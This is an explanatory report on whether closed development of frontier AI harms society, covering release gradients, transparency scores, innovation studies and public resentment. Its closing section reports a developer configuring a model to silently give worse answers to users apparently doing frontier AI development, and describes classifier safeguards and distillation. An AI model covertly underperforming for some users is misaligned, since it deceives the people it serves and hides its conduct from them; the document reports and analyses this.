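# Does closed development of frontier AI harm society? Secrecy, resentment and the ability to build on AI

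## What closed development means, and how closed frontier AI has become

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them and sell access over the internet. All three practise closed development, which means they withhold a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data, the methods used to build it and, in some cases, the fact that it exists. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of somewhat weaker models for anyone to download.

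Critics say closed development harms society by stopping outsiders from building on the technology and by breeding resentment and distrust. In both cases, they compare today's world with one in which companies had released more of the same models.

The complaint that closed development limits what people can build holds only if there are products, research or repairs that people would do with a more open model but cannot do with a closed one. Secrecy alone proves little, because many firms already pay for access to closed models and build on them. People must also have no substitute for the closed model. If an open model of similar ability is released six months later, most projects are delayed by six months, and only work that needed the best model immediately is lost for good.

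The complaint about resentment depends on more assumptions. People must resent the companies, and secrecy must cause some of that resentment beyond what worries about jobs, safety or concentrated wealth already explain. More openness must then reduce the resentment, which is uncertain because disclosure can give people new reasons to be angry. Finally, the resentment must do harm, and distrust that leads legislators to write a sensible law is hard to count as harmful.

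Defenders of secrecy reject the comparison because, they argue, companies fund research by keeping its results to themselves, so a more open world would have fewer or weaker models. They add that published weights help criminals as well as engineers. That argument depends on the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it.

### What a developer can open or withhold

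"More open" can mean many things, because a model has several parts and a developer can release one without the others.

Training adjusts the weights, often many billions of numbers, until the model performs well on its training examples. Anyone with the finished weights and large enough computers can run, study and change the model, and the original developer cannot take it back.

Training data are the examples a model learns from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes public datasets, pages collected from the web by software, records of customers' use, licensed material, new work by paid contributors and text generated by AI models. People need the data, or a good description of them, to find out whether a model learned from private messages or had already seen the questions on a test where its maker reports a high score.

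The training method consists of the stages of training, the objective at each stage, the code, and the amount of computing. Competitors need it to build an equal model and scientists to check a published result.

Most outsiders get none of these parts. They use an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, change the model or withdraw it. People and organisations that build products or research on someone else's model are called downstream developers. They often want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task. Anyone who has the weights can do this, but API customers can do it only if the owner offers the service, and only on the owner's terms.

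A little of what developers withhold still gets out. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, describes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) how outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running a testing tool through the company's API. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

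Solaiman sorts what a developer might release into three overlapping groups: access to the model, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (data, documentation, test results), and components that help them replicate it (code, settings, a technical paper). The two complaints about closed development call for different releases, because people who want to build mostly need the model, while people who distrust the company mostly want to know what it did and what it knew. A developer could therefore fully address one complaint without addressing the other.

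### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman's paper also arranges releases along a gradient of six steps, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions of the model over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
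| Hosted | A website or app that takes requests and returns answers | ChatGPT at its launch |
| API | A connection for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without everything behind them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the volunteer research project BigScience |

More open release makes audits and independent research easier but misuse harder to control. The owner of a model offered through an API can track what each customer does and limit how much they can do, while someone with a downloaded copy can remove its safety controls without anyone knowing. Structured access falls in the middle of the gradient. It lets outsiders use or study a model under conditions the developer sets, without receiving the weights.

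The steps in this scheme overlap somewhat. Staged release is a timetable, and a model released this way may end up at any of the other steps. Gating, or choosing who gets access, can apply at several steps, since a company can restrict an API or a download to approved people. Gating works badly for downloads. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, and the weights leaked within 12 days.

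The difference between the last two steps causes the most confusion in public debate. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, even if the developer discloses nothing else. A model is open source only if the developer releases the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI the same way. Newspapers and company executives often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Björkegren (2026) points out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but withhold the data and code that produced them.

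### How the leading developers closed their models

OpenAI was fairly open at first. When it was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, and it released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. It released GPT-2 more cautiously in 2019, citing the risk that such models could do harm, for example by powering influence campaigns. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, ending with the full weights, and studied possible misuse in the meantime. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, and customers could use the model only through an API.

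Other large companies moved the same way. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, and that models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be more open, while stronger ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Worry about dangerous capabilities could explain this pattern, but a commercial motive could explain it equally well. Björkegren records that some observers noticed at the time that companies became secretive when their models became worth paying for.

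OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, the make-up of its training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not say how much each counted. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold weights and perhaps some details of method, but a much weaker reason to withhold the sources of the data. Competition can justify withholding nearly everything the report left out.

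In September 2024 OpenAI also began hiding part of its models' output. Its new model, o1, wrote out a long passage of reasoning before it answered, but users saw only a summary, even though API customers paid for the full text. OpenAI cited the user's experience, its competitive advantage and a wish to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Showing the full reasoning could help competitors because it is very useful for distillation, which means training another model on the output.

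Meta was for some time the main American exception. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its language model Llama to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them to the public a week later. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Many developers built variants on these models. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the public could use the model through the company's app and website, while a few selected partners got a private preview of the API. Fortune (2026) called Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of the rivals Meta had once set itself against, and added that Meta hoped to open later versions.

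Meta partly did so on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that runs on a personal computer. Reuters noted in *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all closed and that Chinese companies led among open-weight developers. In an essay published with the release, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

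In one week of October, Meta released both a closed model and an open-weight one. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that on the 12th Meta launched a new family of models that it says can compete at the frontier. The strongest, Muse Wonder, is closed, and Meta sells it through an API and subscriptions of up to $200 a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Three days later Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion weights, which can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

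Meta now sells its best model and gives away the one before it. Google and OpenAI do something similar on a smaller scale, offering the open-weight Gemma and gpt-oss families alongside their closed flagship models. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe individual models better than they describe companies. The most closed models include those that developers use internally and have not released, and those released only to a restricted group, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

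### What companies disclose about their models

Publishing a model's weights is different from disclosing information about it. The fullest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses.) The Index has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough about its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, publishing the weights earns one point. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing and energy, 30 concern the model itself and its testing, and 36 concern how people use it and with what effects.

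The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about their training data, the computing used in training, how customers use the models, and the resulting effects on the economy. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. No company disclosed enough about the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much a high test score reflects ability rather than memory. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, while the image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 14.

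Some of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from changes in measurement rather than greater secrecy. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new topics and set stricter standards for several old ones, so that a disclosure now has to be useful to earn its point. Four companies were also new to the Index, and all four scored below the average. The earlier rise was partly due to method as well. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, which led them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to search for the missing information themselves.

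Some of the fall is still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and stopped in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments. A company's refusal to fill in the form is also slight evidence of a real fall. But nobody can say how many of the 17 points would have been lost if the measure had stayed the same. It seems that disclosure was poor in 2023, improved under direct pressure from the researchers, and slipped when the companies lost interest.

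The scores also show that a company can release its model's weights and still disclose little else. Five of the 13 companies released the weights of their flagship model. As a group they scored higher than the rest, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models have been far more influential, averaged 30, compared with about 35 for the eight closed developers. Users of a DeepSeek model can study and alter it freely, but on this evidence they know no more about how it was made than OpenAI's customers know about GPT.

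### Training data and research code

The same gap appears among the models that people download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Trained annotators labelled 2,875 of the most popular models by hand. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made the data available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025. In 2025, downloads of models with open weights and undisclosed data overtook downloads of models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for the first time.

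The change in what people download explains part of this. Before late 2022 the typical download was a small model such as Google's BERT, which helps software to search or classify text. By 2025 the average download was a hundred times larger, and many of the popular models were commercial products from competing companies. Longpre and colleagues measured a shift in popularity towards models with secret data, which doesn't necessarily mean that the same developers became more secretive. Either way, downstream developers usually no longer get the data behind a popular open model.

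Academic AI research, unlike frontier AI, became more open between 2014 and 2024, but that trend may have reversed in 2025. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences over that decade. Among papers that report experiments, the share offering open code rose from 13% to 69%. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) studied five conferences from 2021 to 2025, including three of the same ones, and reported a marked decline in code sharing in 2025.

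The two studies hardly contradict each other. Coakley and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the reported decline. They counted any paper that mentions a link to code, without checking the link, and left out purely theoretical papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues included theoretical papers, tried to copy each repository (the online folder that holds a project's code) and checked whether it contained anything that runs. Some repositories were dead or held only a short introductory file. By this stricter test, the 2024 share was around half.

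"Marked" is also a strong word for most of the 2025 decline. In Hicsonmez and colleagues' yearly counts, the share of accepted papers with any working code fell by about seven points at ICCV, a computer-vision conference held every two years. It fell by one to two points at three other conferences and rose slightly at ICML. The share with code for training a model, rather than just running a finished one, fell at all five, and by about 11 points at both ICCV and NeurIPS. The NeurIPS figure is somewhat uncertain because the software sometimes picked the wrong link, and 41% of the links it picked there in 2025 led to nothing it could copy, up from 25% a year earlier. If the fall in training code is real, it matters more than the change in the share of papers with any working code, because others need training code to rebuild a result.

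Neither study provides much evidence about frontier developers. Hicsonmez and colleagues list the usual reasons for missing code as lack of time to tidy it, the departure of whoever wrote it, and a company's refusal to disclose it. Only the last is closed development. More important, a conference can count only the papers it receives. Coakley and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with an author from industry has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that the remaining industry papers may effectively be academic research. If a company stops publishing its methods altogether, it drops out of these statistics, and the share of papers with open code can rise as a result.

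## The argument that closed development holds back people who build on AI

Many critics of closed development are engineers and investors who want to build on frontier models but can do so only on the owners' terms. They claim that secrecy at the frontier reduces invention elsewhere. Nobody has measured this directly for AI, but researchers have tested similar claims in programming contests, genetics and mouse research.

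### A frontier open only by permission

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warned of a "permissioned frontier", meaning that scientists may soon be able to work on the best AI systems only by joining one of a handful of secretive companies. Training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total. University researchers made many of the discoveries behind these systems, but most cannot get access to the latest ones.

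Konwinski compares AI with the early internet. Telephone and computer companies had commercial reasons to turn it into a closed network, but Vint Cerf, who helped to write the rules by which networks exchange data, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web, kept the foundations open. Other people then built cloud computing and much of the modern software industry on them without asking permission. The comparison shows how useful an open foundation can be, but it does little to show how to pay for one. Copying a set of rules costs almost nothing, while every new frontier model takes billions in new spending. Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research centre with its own computers and access to the best models, though he expects that it would still have less money than the largest AI companies. He doesn't ask those companies to publish everything.

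Ben Brooks made a similar case a year earlier in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI had just released its open-weight gpt-oss, two days before the closed GPT-5, and Brooks thought companies were starting to give away older abilities and sell new ones as a routine. If this continued, he argued, everyone who needs a capable model, including small businesses and public agencies, would depend on a few paid services that they cannot inspect, adapt or control. He called this "digital feudalism". Brooks conceded that open alternatives may not appear, because perhaps only a few rich companies can afford to develop frontier models, and those that give them away may stop doing so or restrict commercial use.

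On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter to American policymakers in support of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Four days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports had appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expected competition among many model makers to lower prices, and noted that an organisation with its own copy of a model cannot become locked in to one supplier. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to help researchers and startups get computing power and shared datasets.

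Nvidia's copy of the letter (2026) lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 270, including Google and Amazon. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the newsletter AI Central.

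Some of the signatories stand to gain a great deal from open models. Microsoft and Nvidia rely on them to increase demand for their cloud services and chips, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. Someone who downloads a free model still needs a computer to run it, and can spend on computing what they save on the model. Startups benefit differently, by using foreign open-weight models as a cheaper substitute for frontier APIs. Two days before the letter, 179 of them wrote to the White House asking to keep their access to these models. The signatories may still be right, but these interests make the length of their list weak evidence for their position.

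The letter also contains no demands on closed developers. OpenAI and Google signed it and still keep their flagship models closed, and Meta signed it while keeping the weights of Muse Spark secret. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on the same day that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. The signatories therefore agree that open models should exist, which is a weaker position than Konwinski's or Brooks's view that closed models do harm by dominating the frontier.

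### How secrecy could slow other people's work

People without access to a model's weights cannot check it properly or repair it. With the weights, Brooks argues, an auditor can look for hidden faults before anyone relies on the model, and a specialist in medicine or law can fine-tune it for work that its maker doesn't understand. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of the French company Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts are evidence of a lot of experimenting, but we can't tell from them how many of the versions anybody uses, or how many their makers could have produced by fine-tuning a closed model through an API.

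Scientists who use a model through a company's API also can't repeat their experiments once the company changes or withdraws the version they used. Publishing the weights would solve this problem, although scientists would still need the training data and method to rebuild the model.

Another worry is that relying on a rented model can discourage investment. Suppose a company can build a tool on a rented model for $6 million, and the tool will then earn $10 million before the cost of the model. If the company agrees a price for the model before it starts, it will pay at most $4 million. Once it has spent the $6 million, however, it does better to pay any price up to $10 million than to abandon the tool. If the supplier then asks for $5 million, the company will pay and lose $1 million overall. A company that expects this won't build the tool, even though both sides could have profited from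 a price fixed in advance. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Companies could avoid hold-up by signing contracts early, but they often don't. Heidi Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, cites a study of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals which found that only 23% were agreed before the research. One reason may be that the supplier doesn't know what the customer's project will cost, so they cannot agree on a price. Another is that the customer has to describe its idea to negotiate, and a supplier that sells its own products might copy it. Customers of AI companies have some reason to fear this, because the owner of an API can log their requests and also sells its own applications.

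Konwinski gives an example of a supplier using its control. Shortly before he wrote, Anthropic had adopted a policy that let its model give worse answers to people who appeared to be training competing AI systems, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. The episode supports the critics because customers could not have detected the change themselves. It also suggests that a company with a reputation to protect will give way when its customers object, although they can object only to changes they know about. Konwinski's main complaint is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

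Competition limits how much a supplier can take advantage of its customers. In the example above, a company that could move its tool to an equally good model for $1 million would never pay its first supplier more than $1 million above the rival's price. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, thinks switching is getting harder for a reason that has little to do with weights. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), he argues that power is shifting to the software around a model, which controls what an application can read, remember and do. A customer whose records are held in one company's software is stuck there even if good open models are available. He compares such customers with farmers who bought their tractors outright but found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. He advises developers to store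 their records in a portable form and keep a second, open model ready. If Krikorian is right, publishing weights would remove only part of builders' dependence on their suppliers.

### Progress by small refinements and rare leaps

Secrecy may also slow improvement of the best models themselves, since engineers who cannot see the best version have to match it before they can improve on it. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) offer a mathematical account of why this might matter so much. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, AI test scores and Formula 1 racing. In each field, new records came in bursts separated by long stalls, and the longer a stall had lasted, the longer it was likely to continue.

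To explain the pattern, they model a solution as a very large number of parts, each with a score between 0 and 1. The solution's quality is a weighted sum of these scores. Some attempts are leaps, in which the inventor discards the current solution and draws a new random score for every part. The others are refinements, in which the inventor keeps the best existing solution, redraws the score of one part until it improves, then moves to the next.

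Leaps become less likely to succeed as more people make them. If *n* people each make an independent leap, each is equally likely to have the best result, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/*n*. Refiners do much better because they only have to beat the existing version of one part. By the same reasoning, the chance that this version survives *w* redraws is 1/(*w* + 1). Adding these chances over up to *n* redraws gives an average wait of roughly ln *n*, the natural logarithm of *n*, which grows very slowly. A refiner therefore sets records at a rate of about 1/ln *n*.

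Only people who can see the best solution can refine it, and the rest have to leap. The table compares the two rates.

| Attempt | Can see the best solution (1/ln *n*) | Cannot see it (1/*n*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100th | 1 in 4.6 | 1 in 100 | 22 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 145 |
| 10,000th | 1 in 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,086 |

These figures are not forecasts, because Yin and Wang derive how the rates change as attempts accumulate but not the constant that multiplies each rate. If the true rate for outsiders were 20/*n*, the advantage at the 1,000th attempt would be about 7 instead of 145. The advantage grows with the number of attempts whatever the constants are.

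Yin and Wang tested the theory in data-science contests where entrants could not see each other's solutions. The current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/*n*. This fits the theory, but the record holder is often also the most skilled entrant, and skill alone would produce some of the gap.

### What happened when programmers could see the winning code

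Yin and Wang tested the effect of openness using 19 contests that MathWorks, the company that makes the programming language MATLAB, ran between 1998 and 2012. Each contest lasted a week and set a puzzle that was impractical to solve exactly, so entrants could keep finding better approximate solutions. In the first six, everyone could read each entry's code and score as soon as the computer had marked it. From 2004, the organisers hid entries for the first two days and opened them for the rest of the week.

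This change let Yin and Wang compare the hidden days of the later contests with the same stretch of the earlier ones, and with the open days of the later contests. In both comparisons, records accumulated faster during the open periods, with about 2.3 times as many over the same interval.

The hidden days, however, also limited the feedback contestants got on their own programs. According to *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018), entrants received no scores on the first day, even for their own work, and learned only their own rank on the second. Programmers who don't know how well their program performs will have trouble improving it, whether or not they can see other people's code. Some of the 2.3 therefore reflects missing scores rather than missing code. AI companies that hide their weights still publish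 test scores, and customers can try the models.

More records also don't mean proportionately more progress. Miu and colleagues studied the same contests and counted 16 successful small changes for every successful leap, but the average leap improved the score about 11 times as much as the average small change. On those averages, small changes account for roughly 60% of the total improvement. If openness mainly added small changes, 2.3 times as many records would mean much less than 2.3 times the improvement.

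Copying also made the code less varied as each contest went on, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader. Miu and colleagues warn that a crowd refining the leading entry can neglect a better idea that doesn't win immediately. Several secretive companies working separately might preserve more variety than an open field in which everyone starts from the same model.

### Gene data and laboratory mice

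Williams's study measures something closer to what downstream developers do, which is to build on someone else's work to make products and discoveries. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began sequencing every human gene in the 1990s and posted new sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started its own sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Celera's contracts restricted use of its data on 1,682 genes until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who made a commercial discovery had to negotiate a licence.

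By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene, compared with 2.1 per non-Celera gene sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. These raw gaps exaggerate the effect of Celera's restrictions because the public project had already picked out many of the medically important genes. Williams corrected for this by accounting for earlier papers on each gene, following the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and comparing Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. She concluded that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

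The individual estimates vary more widely than that range. With controls for earlier papers, the shortfall in diagnostic tests is about 23% of the average for all genes, and the shortfall in papers is about 15%. When Williams followed each gene over time, the shortfall in papers was about 45%. All the estimates show a shortfall, and the comparison between genes freed in 2002 and 2003 is probably the most persuasive, because earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year it became free. The genes freed in 2003 still lagged in scientific knowledge at the end of the data. Williams could not rule out that an extra year of restriction caused the permanent loss of a full year of research. In AI, a short period when closed models are ahead could likewise cause a lasting delay, even after an open model arrives.

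Williams warns that scientists may have moved from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than the gap suggests. She also warns that Celera may have sped up the whole field, since the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans. Her estimates take Celera's data as given and measure how much its restrictions held back later work.

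A study of research mice found a similar result for academic science. DuPont held patent rights over two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and placed strict conditions on the animals' use, including claims on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded the company to let academics use the mice free of charge and without such claims. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse, and compared the 130 covered by these agreements with the rest.

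Citations to the papers on the freed mice rose relative to the others, by 20 to 40% according to Williams, who cites a 2008 draft of the study. Most of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not cited the mouse before, and the new work covered a wider range of subjects. The published version, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), also reports that more new researchers entered and that scientists did not create fewer engineered mice afterwards. This last finding gives critics of secrecy some support, but it concerns people who use the techniques, so it doesn't show whether a company in DuPont's position would still pay to develop the next technique.

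Openness increased variety among the mouse researchers and reduced it among the MATLAB programmers, probably because biologists could use the same mouse to study many different diseases, while the programmers in each contest were all competing for the best score on the same puzzle. People who build products on AI are more like the biologists, and engineers competing to top a particular AI benchmark are more like the programmers.

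Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or investment. This finding and Williams's earlier one on Celera could both be right. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, so scientists can read the sequence even when someone owns the rights, whereas Celera sold access to its data and bound users by contract. If this difference explains the results, the critics have a stronger case against secrecy and restrictive contracts than against intellectual property in general. Closed AI companies rely more on secrecy and contracts than on patents.

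### How well the comparisons fit AI

The MATLAB contests leave out the cost of making the first version. Prizes were nominal, such as a branded T-shirt, and entrants competed mostly for reputation, so they lost no income by publishing their code. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model might not have made it if rivals could copy it immediately. The contests measure how much people gain by sharing existing solutions, but they cannot show how many solutions people would create without the prospect of profit.

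Refining a model also takes far more resources than refining a contest entry. A contestant could copy the leading program, alter a few lines and submit it within minutes. An engineer with open weights needs powerful computers to test a serious change to a large model, and the next frontier model may come from a new training run with better methods. Yin and Wang's argument therefore supports publishing methods at least as much as publishing weights. Their claim about frontier AI is a prediction from their theory. They used data from 385 AI benchmark tasks to help establish the general pattern of bursts and stalls, but not to compare open with closed development.

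Outsiders in AI also have more to work from than the theory assumes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a model near the frontier that their own engineers can refine, and other developers can learn from published test scores or train on a closed model's answers. These all reduce the disadvantage shown in the table, but none gives an outsider the full solution that a MATLAB contestant could read.

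A drug company that subscribed to Celera's data received the gene sequences themselves and could study them as it liked, while an API customer receives only a model's answers. But the drug company also had to negotiate a separate licence for any commercial discovery, and Williams traces much of the lost research to the difficulty of those negotiations. API customers can usually sell what they build under standard terms and prices, without describing their product to anyone. Because of these differences, the 20 to 30% figure cannot serve as an estimate of how much closed AI holds back builders.

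The results for the two kinds of mice suggest which work closed AI might hold back. Before the agreements, scientists had great difficulty getting Cre-lox mice at all, and afterwards citations rose in basic research journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed further licences as their work approached a product, and after the agreements citations rose in applied journals. An ordinary business that needs only a model's answers already has a kind of access that Cre-lox researchers lacked, and its main risk is that the terms will change. Scientists who want to study how a frontier model works are in much the same position as Cre-lox researchers before 1998.

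## The argument that secrecy breeds resentment

Closed development can cause scientists and engineers to lose their projects. Critics say it also reduces public goodwill toward the companies, because people resent a few firms making important decisions in private. Most of the evidence for this is what angry people have written and done, and secrecy was only one of their complaints.

### How secrecy could produce resentment

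Sneha Revanur (2024) made an early version of the argument in a Time essay, *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*. She was the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, a youth movement for safer AI. Her main example was OpenAI's exit paperwork. Departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was removing this language, but Revanur thought a broader culture of secrecy remained. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had also reportedly failed to give Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their latest models, despite public promises. She described an "evisceration of trust" in companies that were shaping everyone's future "without the rest of us having a say".

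Revanur wanted enforceable limits on AI and a place for young people in the debate, and Encode Justice had drawn up 22 recommendations, including a ban on fully automated weapons. She did not ask the companies to publish their weights, and publishing them would not stop a company from silencing its former staff.

Later critics share two of her grievances, that the public cannot check what the companies claim and that it has no say in what they do. They add that the companies write rules that suit themselves and shut people out of a technology built partly on other people's work.

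Anthropic's warnings about its own models show why people are suspicious of claims they cannot check. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, which it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, and gave it to a few selected organisations. Most outsiders could not tell whether the warning was accurate, mistaken or a form of advertising. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's statements about risk did not hold up to scrutiny, and that public fear "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor". The evaluation group METR tested the next version, Mythos 5, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below the level of the company's own engineers, but people without such access have to trust testers whom Anthropic engaged.

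People can suspect that a company's rules are self-serving even when no one is lying. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026), the analyst Ben Thompson accepts that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they care more about the dangers of AI than their rivals do. He also notes that every policy they derive from this belief is good for business. When a rule is both safe and profitable, outsiders who can't see how the company chose it can't tell which reason mattered more.

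Large companies, as well as campaigners, worry about exclusion. Thompson quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who warned that there is "no societal permission" for an AI future that hollows out entire industries while all the value goes to a few models. Thompson adds that Microsoft could be one of the losers, which gives Nadella a reason to issue the warning.

More disclosure would help with only some of these grievances. If a company published its test results and the reasoning behind its rules, outsiders could check its claims and judge its motives, but they would still have no vote on its decisions and could not build on its model without permission.

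### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic hid a restriction from its customers, then stopped hiding it within two days but kept it in place. The episode, which Konwinski cited as an example of a supplier's control, offers a rare chance to see how much of people's anger was about the concealment.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of Mythos's class that the public could use. Trusted partners got the same weights under the name Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, the difference was Fable's added safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests on dangerous subjects, which the launch announcement listed as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user received a message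 about the switch.

On page 13 of the system card, Anthropic described a fourth subject that it had left out of the announcement. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), written the day after the release, reproduces it in full. Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. It said "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers worse by changing the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

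Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction, but neither explains why it hid the restriction. First, it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

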